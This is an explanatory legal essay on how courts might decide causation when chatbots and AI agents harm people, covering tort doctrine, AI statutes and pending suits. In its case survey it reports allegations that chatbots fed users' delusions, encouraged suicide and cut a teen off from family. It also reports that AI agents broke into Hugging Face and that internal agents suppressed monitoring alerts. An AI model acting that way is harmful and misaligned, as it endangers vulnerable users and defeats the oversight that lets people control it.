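Defendants sometimes use the word "substantial" to argue that, although they caused the harm, they contributed too little to be liable. The court in *Mitchell* disapproved of this use. According to a later ruling in the California notes, even a very minor force is a substantial factor if it causes harm. The Restatement (Third) drops the phrase "substantial factor", partly because it leads to this confusion. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, a law journal post that cites *Mitchell*, Ayanian expects negligence claims over chatbots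 to be decided on causation and to depend heavily on the facts.

### When each of two causes would have been enough

If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither is a cause under the but-for test, because neither was necessary. Each person who started a fire could blame the other, and the owner would get nothing. Section 27 of the Restatement (Third) prevents this by counting each of several acts as a factual cause if each would have been a but-for cause in the absence of the others. California judges reach the same result by leaving out the sentence in the jury instruction about harm that would have occurred anyway.

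The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more general test in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions that actually existed. In his example, seven factories each release one unit of pollution into a river, and five units are enough to cause the harm. No single factory's unit is necessary for the harm, since the other six are enough. But each unit is necessary to a set of five that is just sufficient, so all seven factories are causes. The test closely resembles Rothman's model of component causes, which epidemiologists developed separately. A California appeal court reasoned similarly in *Major v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco*, holding that partial combinations of causes can also be sufficient.

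If Dana injures someone after two models have each given her complete instructions, both replies are causes under section 27 and under Wright's test. Section 27 fits badly if she consulted only one model and would otherwise have used the other, because the second model never replied. Wright's test handles this case better, because the reply Dana followed was part of a set of conditions that actually produced the injury. Under that test, the company behind the reply can't deny causation merely by pointing to help that Dana could have found elsewhere, though a court that applied the but-for test strictly might accept that argument.

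### Material contribution in England

English and Scottish claimants can sometimes succeed by proving that the defendant materially contributed to an illness. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker had inhaled silica dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the employer liable because the dust from that source had made more than a negligible contribution to his lung disease.

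The House of Lords went further in *McGhee v National Coal Board*. A worker at a brick kiln developed dermatitis after cycling home each day covered in brick dust, because his employer provided no showers. The employer had not breached its duty by exposing him to dust at work, and nobody could tell whether the extra exposure on the way home had made the difference. The worker still won, and Lord Reid said it was enough that one of two causes was the employer's fault.

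But a later claimant lost when the possible causes were of different kinds. Deka Chambers' *Indivisible Injury and the Material Contribution Test* (2023) contrasts *McGhee*, where brick dust was the only possible cause, with *Wilsher*, where a baby's eye condition had five. The hospital had negligently given him too much oxygen, which was one of the five. Its negligence wasn't evidence that the oxygen, rather than one of the other four, had injured him.

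In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had exposed them to it. Scientists couldn't establish whose asbestos was responsible, so every claim would have failed the but-for test. The House of Lords held each employer liable for materially increasing the risk. In *Barker v Corus UK Ltd* (2006), it limited each employer's payment to its share of the risk, but Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months. Courts can still apportion damages this way for other diseases. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), six employers had each exposed a man to asbestos before he developed lung cancer, and the Court of Appeal upheld damages in proportion to the risk each had added.

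Martin could rely on *Bonnington* if the chatbot made his illness worse night by night, as more dust makes a lung disease worse. Foster (2023), in *'Material contribution' should be seen as an example of the 'but for' test*, argues that this is not really a different test from "but for". That is easy to accept when severity depends on the dose, since the worker would have been less ill without the wrongful dust. But if the dispute is whether the chatbot, a bereavement or a missed prescription set off Martin's relapse, the case looks more like *Wilsher*, and he would need evidence that it was the chatbot. *Fairchild* probably wouldn't help, because judges have confined it to possible causes that work in much the same way.

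English law has no special rule for AI. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues) sets out how existing law applies to harm that nobody intended. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, this July 2026 statement is not binding, and its central conclusion is that familiar doctrines, including causation, are flexible enough.

### Victims who were already vulnerable

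Defendants are liable for the full injury they cause, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. Lawyers call this the eggshell-skull rule, after an imagined victim whose skull breaks from a blow that would only bruise most people.

The rule can cover mental illness. In *Steinhauser v. Hertz* (1970), a 14-year-old girl was physically unhurt in a car crash but began to behave strangely within minutes, and doctors later diagnosed schizophrenia. The trial judge led the jury to think she couldn't recover damages if she was already predisposed to the illness. A federal appeals court ordered a new trial, because the crash could have set off schizophrenia in a vulnerable girl. It added that the defendants could try to show she would probably have developed it anyway, which would reduce the damages.

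A predisposition can therefore reduce what a defendant pays without defeating the claim. If Martin spent 30 days in hospital but would have spent 10 had the company not been careless, the company owes him for the extra 20 days and their consequences. If he would have had the same relapse two years later anyway, it owes him for two years of lost health.

Separating the old harm from the new is often difficult. Lord Phillips distinguished divisible diseases such as asbestosis, which get worse with each exposure, from indivisible ones such as mesothelioma, whose severity doesn't depend on the dose. Judges can divide responsibility for a divisible disease, though he admitted the division may be "rough and ready". Psychosis could count as either, since its onset may be indivisible but its length and severity can be divided. In *BAE Systems v Konczak* (2017), the English Court of Appeal encouraged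 judges to look for a rational way to divide even psychiatric harm. In some American states, a defendant must pay for the whole condition if the jury can't separate the pre-existing part.

Damages may also fall if the victim was at fault. Suppose a jury values Martin's losses at $300,000 and assigns 20 per cent of the fault to him because he ignored his doctor's warnings about the chatbot. In California he would receive $240,000. His vulnerability isn't a fault, so the jury can't assign a percentage to it. Unlike the shares of cases that different causes account for, the jury's percentages always add up to 100, because they divide responsibility.

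### Suicide and other people's crimes

Scope of liability matters most when someone acts deliberately between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Lawyers say such an act may "break the chain of causation", although the earlier conduct usually remains a but-for cause.

American courts traditionally treated suicide as an act that breaks the chain of causation. They made exceptions if the defendant's wrong had brought on a mental state in which the person couldn't control the impulse, or if the defendant had a duty to protect that person, as a hospital or prison may have. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court distinguished an uncontrollable impulse from a choice that the person understood and could have resisted. It was stricter with defendants whose wrongs were intentional. Whether an impulse was uncontrollable is hard to prove, since few records could show whether a person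 in despair was still able to stop.

English judges have moved further from the traditional rule. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory worker became severely depressed after a machine nearly killed him, and he took his own life about six years later. The House of Lords held his employer liable for the death because it had resulted from the depression. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (2000), a man died by suicide in a police cell although officers knew he was at risk. The police could not argue that his act broke the chain of causation, because they had a duty to prevent it. The Lords halved the damages, however, because he was partly responsible for his death.

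Under an older American Restatement, another person's act, even a crime, does not remove liability if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a California radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The station was liable because such a race was a foreseeable result of the contest.

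If a company has a duty to stop its model from helping people like Dana hurt others, her crime is the risk the company was supposed to guard against. The company could still argue that it had no such duty, that its safeguards were reasonable, or that her plan was too unusual to foresee. Dana also remains responsible. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 620. Causation* (2024), an instruction for criminal trials, carelessness by the victim or someone else does not excuse a defendant whose act was a substantial factor in a death.

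### A risk ratio of 1.5 in court

When the evidence is statistical, courts often separate general causation, meaning that the exposure can cause this kind of harm, from specific causation, meaning that it did so in the plaintiff's case. A good study finding that heavy chatbot use multiplies the risk of a psychotic episode by 1.5 would be strong evidence of general causation. For specific causation, many judges have looked for a risk ratio above 2, because that makes the excess fraction more than one half.

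In *XYZ v Schering* (2002), women sued the makers of certain contraceptive pills over blood clots. An English judge found that the pills had probably multiplied the risk by about 1.7 compared with older pills. Both sides had accepted that the claims required the pills to have more than doubled the risk, so the women lost. American judges applied similar reasoning to a drug for morning sickness in the federal *Daubert* decision of 1995 and the Texas case *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997).

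Greif, the defendant in *Sienkiewicz*, also argued that the claimant had to show a doubling of risk. The claimant's mother, Enid Costello, had developed mesothelioma, and her work for Greif had added only 18 per cent to her asbestos exposure from the general environment. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, the excess fraction is 0.18 divided by 1.18, or about 15 per cent. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Greif's appeal because, under the special rule for mesothelioma, a material increase in risk was enough.

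No such rule exists for psychosis. In the earlier example of a million heavy users, 1,190 would have an episode without heavy use. Here we assume that all of this heavy use results from a wrongful design, that there is no confounding, and that the courts apply the doubled-risk rule to every claim.

| Risk ratio | Cases | Cases added | Cases for which the company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,785 | 595 | 0 |
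| 1.9 | 2,261 | 1,071 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 2,499 | 1,309 | 2,499 |

At a ratio of 1.5, the company compensates none of the 595 people it harmed, while at 2.1 it compensates everyone who fell ill, including the 1,190 who would have fallen ill anyway. A company that can keep the ratio just below 2 therefore has little financial reason to reduce it further.

A serious argument for the rule is that it can lead to fewer wrong verdicts. If the courts know nothing else about the plaintiffs, and the excess fraction is the true probability of causation, rejecting all 1,785 claims at a ratio of 1.5 leads to 595 wrong verdicts, while accepting them all leads to 1,190. But if the exposure also made illnesses occur earlier, as in Greenland and Robins's leukaemia example, the true probability of causation can be well above one half at the same ratio.

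Courts usually also know something about the plaintiff. Suppose the odds that the chatbot made the difference are 1 to 2, as the ratio of 1.5 implies, and Martin then shows that he had been well for years and had no symptoms before the long conversations began. If this history is three times as likely when the chatbot made the difference as when it didn't, the odds become 3 to 2, a probability of 60 per cent, and he should win. The Supreme Court of New Jersey took a similar approach in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), an asbestos case. It declined to treat a ratio of 2 as a strict requirement and allowed experts to consider the individual's circumstances.

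### Paying in proportion

Courts disagree about whether patients can recover damages for a lost chance. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay had reduced a patient's chance of surviving cancer for ten years from 42 to 25 per cent. The patient couldn't show that he would probably have survived with prompt treatment, and the House of Lords narrowly refused to compensate him for the reduced chance. Massachusetts accepted such claims for medical negligence in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). A California appeal court had rejected them in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991).

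If courts extended this idea to chatbots, they would need to calculate damages carefully. In *Matsuyama* the court multiplied the full damages by the difference between the patient's chances before and after the negligence. Martin's chance of staying well fell from 98 to 97 per cent, so with damages of $300,000 he would get $3,000. If only the 1,500 predisposed users who fell ill could claim, the company would pay $4.5 million for 500 extra cases that cost $150 million. Multiplying the full damages by the excess fraction, which is one third, would instead give each of them $100,000 and bring the total to the correct $150 million. Each person would still receive the wrong amount, because 500 of them should receive full damages and the other 1,000 nothing, but nobody can tell who belongs to which group.

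Market-share liability addresses a different uncertainty, about who made a harmful product. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer because their mothers had taken a drug called DES during pregnancy, but they did not know which company had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed them to recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. Chatbot users generally know which product they used, so this approach would seldom help them. It might be more useful after an attack with an unidentified open-weight model, although some models could have helped the attacker far more than others.

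### Material contribution in California's and New York's AI laws

California's *SB 53* (2025) uses some of the same language in its rules for AI developers. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The 595 extra psychotic episodes would not qualify, since each is a separate event.

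The statute doesn't define "materially contribute". Under the English legal test, the phrase would cover any contribution that is more than negligible, and it would be strange to require the model to be the main cause of an attack that a person planned. But no court seems to have settled the meaning, and a developer has to judge the risk before any harm occurs.

California excludes information that a model provides if it is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from something other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer therefore can't defend itself by pointing to a competitor's model that gives the same answer, an argument that would let risk build up over a series of releases. It can point to a web page, even one that Dana would never have found. In the earlier formula, the exclusion amounts to assuming that every user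 would have switched to the public source. It probably wouldn't cover a model's diagnosis of Dana's own failed step, though, because no public page is likely to contain that.

New York will apply the same definition and exclusion from 1 January 2027, under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1420* (2026). That section is part of the RAISE Act, as amended by a bill the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The Assembly's version of the amendment, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, gives victims no new right to sue for violations. It also leaves developers free to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. Anyone Dana injured would still have to rely on ordinary negligence or product law, which the amendment leaves in place.

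### Europe's presumptions of causation

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will do more for injured people. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May from 9 December). It counts software as a product, a point still disputed in American cases, but exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. Compensation extends to medically recognised psychological harm.

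Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but they don't have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In Martin's case the baseline would again be a safer chatbot, because the defect must have caused the damage.

He would have help with the evidence. If he can make his claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant material, which might include its safety tests and its records of his conversations. If it fails to do so, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. There are also two presumptions about causation:

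1. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect".
2. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite the disclosure, the court presumes a defect, causation or both, provided the claimant shows that what the court is to presume is likely.

The first would help Martin only if he could persuade a court that psychotic relapse is a typical result of using an overly agreeable chatbot, which current studies don't establish. The second is harder to interpret because the directive doesn't define "likely". If it means more likely than not, it adds little in countries that already use that standard, but a lot where judges normally expect near certainty. European courts could already infer causation without a scientific consensus. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes *Sanofi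 Pasteur*, a 2017 vaccine case in which the EU's Court of Justice allowed national judges to rely on serious, specific and consistent evidence.

Under the directive, a third party's act that contributed to the damage does not reduce a company's liability to the victim, so the company couldn't pay less merely because Dana had committed a crime. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault.

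Companies can rebut all these presumptions, and they may well use the doubled-risk argument to do so. Suppose Martin proves a defect and the court presumes that it caused his relapse. The company could cite a study showing a risk ratio of 1.5 and argue that two thirds of such relapses would have happened anyway. A judge would then have to decide whether a statistic about other users is enough to rebut a presumption about Martin.

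## How have courts treated technology harms to people already at risk?

No jury seems to have decided yet whether a chatbot caused a user's illness or death. The lawsuits have so far produced allegations, denials, settlements and a few procedural rulings. In the closest case, a young woman won a verdict against Meta and YouTube in March 2026, although the companies said her difficulties began before she used either platform.

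How much we can learn about causation from a ruling depends on the stage of the case. If a company asks for dismissal at the start, the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. At summary judgment, shortly before trial, the judge decides whether the evidence leaves anything for a jury to decide. No one decides whether the product probably made a difference until the trial itself.

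| Case | Harm alleged | Position in December 2026 | Finding on causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine v. OpenAI | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Part of the coordinated cases | None reported |
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases | Suicides, delusions and other psychological harm | Pending in San Francisco | None reported |
| Lyons v. OpenAI | A killing and a suicide | Pending in federal court | None reported |
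| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Settled | None |
| K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube | Depression, anxiety and other harms | Verdict under appeal | Negligence was a substantial factor |
| California v. OpenAI | A break-in by AI agents, and danger to the public | Filed in November | None |

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a Californian high school student, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for homework, became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about suicide methods. He might have found the information elsewhere, so the availability argument could apply to that part of the claim. It doesn't apply to the allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to his family, who might have helped him.

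OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said Raine had told the chatbot that for several years before he first used it, he had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had misused the product.

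The earlier risk factors make it more likely that he would have died anyway, but they fall well short of proving it, because most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. His parents could accept this entire history and still argue that he was exactly the kind of user for whom a company needs safeguards.

The chatbot's 100 directions to seek help are mainly evidence of how careful it was. To judge them, we would need to know how often he raised the subject, since 100 good replies out of 110 is very different from 100 out of 1,000. Even then, we would not know what the remaining replies did. The misuse argument is mostly about responsibility. A person can break a product's rules and still be harmed by a defect in it, and a court might well expect a company to foresee that teenagers will try to get round its safeguards.

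### From twelve cases to 33

In November 2025, lawyers for seven other plaintiffs or families asked for a single judge to handle their cases and Raine's together. Five of these eight cases concerned a death, and in the other three the users were suing for themselves. OpenAI supported the request, while Raine's father opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco County Superior Court granted it in *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The order covered twelve cases by then, and he put them all on hold until a trial judge was assigned. He found that the cases were complex and suitable for joint handling, but made no finding on whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone.

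In the memorandum supporting the request, the lawyers blamed ChatGPT's agreeableness, humanlike manner, memory for intimate details and constant availability. They alleged that such chatbots can worsen existing mental health problems and contribute to new ones. Alleging both makes sense because it covers users with no psychiatric history who say ChatGPT made them ill, as well as users with a long history who say it made them worse.

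At least one later plaintiff bases his claim entirely on amplification. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who had shared intense delusions with ChatGPT. He alleges that the chatbot drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He needs to show that a safer chatbot would have left him better off, which may be hard if he was already severely ill when the conversations began. He does not need to prove that the chatbot caused his bipolar disorder or his first delusion.

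Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. His father said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. He said the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a flourishing life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Causation would depend partly on who introduced the concept of eudaimonia and whether the chatbot gave it a darker meaning. The 32 mentions would be much weaker evidence if Mathias had found the concept in a philosophy book and ChatGPT had merely explained it.

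The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated cases on 1 December. That count can't be used to estimate how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Handling the cases together should help establish shared facts, such as how OpenAI designed and tested its models, but whether the user would have stayed well without ChatGPT is a separate question in each case.

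### Two deaths after the same conversations

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates blame ChatGPT. Adams's estate is suing in one of the coordinated state cases, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court in December 2025, with Emily Lyons as its representative. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case, arguing that the state case would cover the same issues. Seeborg refused in April 2026, as the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports.

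Seeborg reasoned that the killing and the suicide could have different causes. He wrote that whether the chatbot encouraged delusions and violence towards others in a way that caused Adams's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged delusions and self-harm in a way that caused her son's (quoted in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The Daily Journal adds that the claims about warnings could also differ, because they depend on which risks OpenAI knew about, and it might have known more about one risk than the other.

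An invented example shows why he was right to separate them. Suppose men with a certain kind of paranoid illness have a 4 per cent risk of suicide over some period without a chatbot and 5 per cent with one. Their risk of killing someone is 0.1 per cent without a chatbot and 0.4 per cent with one. If there is no confounding and the chatbot protects nobody, it accounts for a fifth of the suicides among chatbot users and three quarters of the killings. Under the usual civil standard of "more likely than not", and with no other evidence, a victim's family would win and the family of a man who took his own life would lose, even if both deaths followed the same conversations.

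The claims also differ in whose vulnerability matters. Adams is not the user in either complaint, so OpenAI can hardly cite a predisposition or misuse of her own. It can still argue that her son would have killed her even without ChatGPT. Seeborg ruled only that the state case might not resolve the federal one, so both could continue, and did not decide any of these questions.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

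In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a character on Character.AI, the company's service that lets users talk to invented personalities. Her lawyers, who later began the coordinated ChatGPT litigation, describe the case as the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company.

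Character Technologies at first relied mainly on the constitutional right to free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. Because the company had asked for dismissal, the judge had to take Garcia's account of the chatbot's influence as true. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. Her case therefore ended before anyone tested how her son would have fared without the chatbot.

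A company can have good reason to settle a case it expects to win, so a settlement is not necessarily an admission of fault. Suppose its lawyers see a 30 per cent chance of losing 10 million dollars at trial, and the trial would cost 2 million. Going to trial would then cost the company 5 million dollars on average, so any settlement below that saves money. The company might also pay more to avoid bad publicity or to keep internal documents from a jury. Families also have reasons to settle, including the risk of getting nothing after years of litigation.

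### K.G.M. and the substantial-factor question

The plaintiff in the social media case, now 20, appears in court papers as K.G.M. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She alleged that features such as endless scrolling and videos that play automatically made her use the platforms compulsively, and that this harmed her mental health. She had also sued the owners of Snapchat and TikTok, who settled days before the trial.

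Her lawyers first had to get their scientific evidence admitted. Eleven experts were ready to testify on whether such features can cause such harms at all. The companies accused them of selecting only studies that suited them, overstating what the data showed, and failing to separate the effects of a platform's features from those of users' posts. Judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed ten of the eleven to testify (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*).

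Kuhl's ruling in the *Social Media Cases* (Los Angeles County Superior Court, 2025) relies heavily on *Garner v. BNSF* (2024), in which a railway worker's son blamed diesel exhaust for his father's lymphoma. No study had established that link, but a California appeal court held that experts could infer it from the wider evidence, because population studies show only associations and someone has to judge whether they are causal. One expert had estimated that the exposure would cause roughly three or four extra cancers per 1,000 people. About 400 in 1,000 Americans develop cancer at some point, so this was far less than a doubling of the overall risk, yet the court let him testify that diesel exhaust was probably a cause.

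Kuhl contrasted this with *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), about a diabetes drug. The plaintiffs' expert had relied on one trial that unexpectedly linked the drug to heart failure, though its investigators warned that the finding might be a false positive. He had also ignored other human studies that found no link. The appeal court upheld the decision to exclude his testimony. The two decisions suggest that someone suing over chatbot psychosis in California would not have to wait until the science is settled, but would need more than one surprising result. Getting an expert's testimony admitted is also easier than proving the case, because the judge checks only whether the reasoning is sound enough to hear, and the jurors then decide whether to believe it.

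In November 2025 Kuhl refused to end the case before trial. Google had argued that K.G.M. lacked evidence of causation and called the issues "undeniably complex". Kuhl agreed that the issues were complex and left them to the jury. Her *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (Los Angeles County Superior Court, 2025) cites K.G.M.'s testimony that automatic playback had contributed to her addiction, and an expert's opinion that such features can cause the harms she described. K.G.M.'s testimony is good evidence of how she felt and what she did, but she could not observe how her childhood would have gone without YouTube, just as Martin could not observe how his winter would have gone without the chatbot.

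Kuhl then had to separate the effects of content from those of platform design, although the two work together. Under Section 230, a federal statute, platforms are generally not liable for what other people post. She told the jurors that they could not hold the companies liable for allowing or recommending such content, only for negligent design or operation that was a substantial factor in the harm (Calvert, 2026, *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*). Yet endless scrolling presumably does much of its harm through the content people see. Kuhl had reasoned in her earlier ruling that a harmful post does not cancel the contribution of the feature that kept the user looking. Chatbots write their own replies, so people who sue over them may have less need to separate content from design.

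At trial, the companies based their defence on K.G.M.'s life before social media. According to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026), they pointed to alleged abuse by her mother, her father's departure when she was three, and her fear that her sister would die by suicide. They said social media had come up only occasionally in her treatment and that nobody had diagnosed her with an addiction. Meta's lawyer also noted that she had used several platforms. This could support an argument about substitutes, since without Instagram she might have spent the same hours on TikTok.

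After nine days of deliberation, a Los Angeles County Superior Court jury found that Meta's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." (*Verdict Form — Meta*, 2026). It found the same for YouTube, and found that each company's failure to warn users was also a substantial factor. The jurors split 10 to 2 on negligence and harm, and 9 to 3 on damages. California requires nine votes out of twelve in a civil case. Each of the ten may have thought causation only slightly more likely than not, so the 10 to 2 split should not be read as an 83 per cent probability of causation.

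The lawyer Casey Waughn points out in *Meta and Google verdict offers roadmap for future liability claims* (Waughn, 2026) that the companies could be liable even if K.G.M.'s surroundings had caused some of her injuries. Nobody asked the jurors whether social media was the main cause of her injuries.

### Who paid, and for how much of the harm

The jury awarded K.G.M. 3 million dollars in compensation and another 3 million to punish the companies. Meta has to pay 70 per cent of the total and YouTube 30 per cent, but these percentages don't measure how much of her illness each company caused.

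The award also doesn't show how ill the jurors thought she would have been without the platforms. Two of them told reporters that the jury had considered what an average person might earn, what K.G.M. had been through and what kind of job she can hold now. The $3 million could be the whole cost of her illness or only the half that the jurors blamed on the companies.

Some critics thought the causal case was weak. Calvert quotes a Wall Street Journal editorial, which said that K.G.M. had been exposed to domestic abuse as a young child, that this can make people more vulnerable to mental illness, and that most children who use social media have no severe problems. The last point is about how often exposure leads to harm. Most shots by Pearl's distant gunman would also do no harm, so it doesn't rule out causation in her case. The first two points are compatible with the verdict, because a compulsive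 design may harm a vulnerable child most. In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, law professor Eric Goldman raises a better objection. He says the companies could argue on appeal that her earlier trauma prevented a clean proof of causation. If the trauma would have produced the same illness by itself, the design made no difference to whether she became ill.

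In June 2026 Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her as finding "substantial evidence" that Meta's design features had caused the harms, regardless of what content K.G.M. had viewed. A judge at this stage asks whether the jury had enough evidence for its conclusion, and reasonable jurors could still have reached the opposite conclusion. KFBK News Radio's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that both companies had appealed by mid-July.

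The verdict applies only to K.G.M., even if it survives appeal, and another jury could reach a different conclusion about another teenager. An appeal ruling on the law would matter more, because it could guide the judges in the chatbot cases. But the verdict does show that a California jury can hear a detailed account of a plaintiff's earlier troubles and still find that a product was a substantial factor in her illness.

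A second Los Angeles trial might have shown whether this was a typical reaction. In September the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Jurors who never heard about it would tend to underestimate how ill the teenagers would have been without the platforms, but hearing a great deal about it might lead them to blame the families and overlook what the platforms added. Meta settled during jury selection, and Snap ended the trial by settling on 2 November (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Companies choose which cases to settle, so the remaining verdicts may not represent all the claims.

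### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The case involves no vulnerable user. Nobody at Hugging Face had a predisposition that OpenAI could cite, and no user had asked for an attack on the company.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably endangers or obstructs the public. He wants a judge to order changes to its practices and make it give up any profits from them. Such an order would mainly address future danger, so the state may not need the kind of individual medical evidence that K.G.M.'s case depended on.

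The dispute is likely to centre on foreseeability. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the break-in as unprecedented, while Bonta says it was "entirely foreseeable". They could both be right, because a harm can be foreseeable even if it has never happened before. A Californian radio station could foresee that its contest, a race to find a disc jockey, might kill someone, whether or not anyone had died in such a race before.

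Bonta also refers to "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). These would help to show that OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in only if they happened before July and the company knew of them. His case also includes OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had managed to suppress monitoring alerts. The report suggests that the danger continues, which matters for a court order, but it can't show what the company knew in July.

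OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This resembles the argument from competitors' models but is weaker, because another laboratory's unsafe agents would not have broken into Hugging Face that week if OpenAI's had stayed in their test environment. And if the whole industry knew of the problem, it is harder for OpenAI to say that it couldn't have foreseen the break-in.
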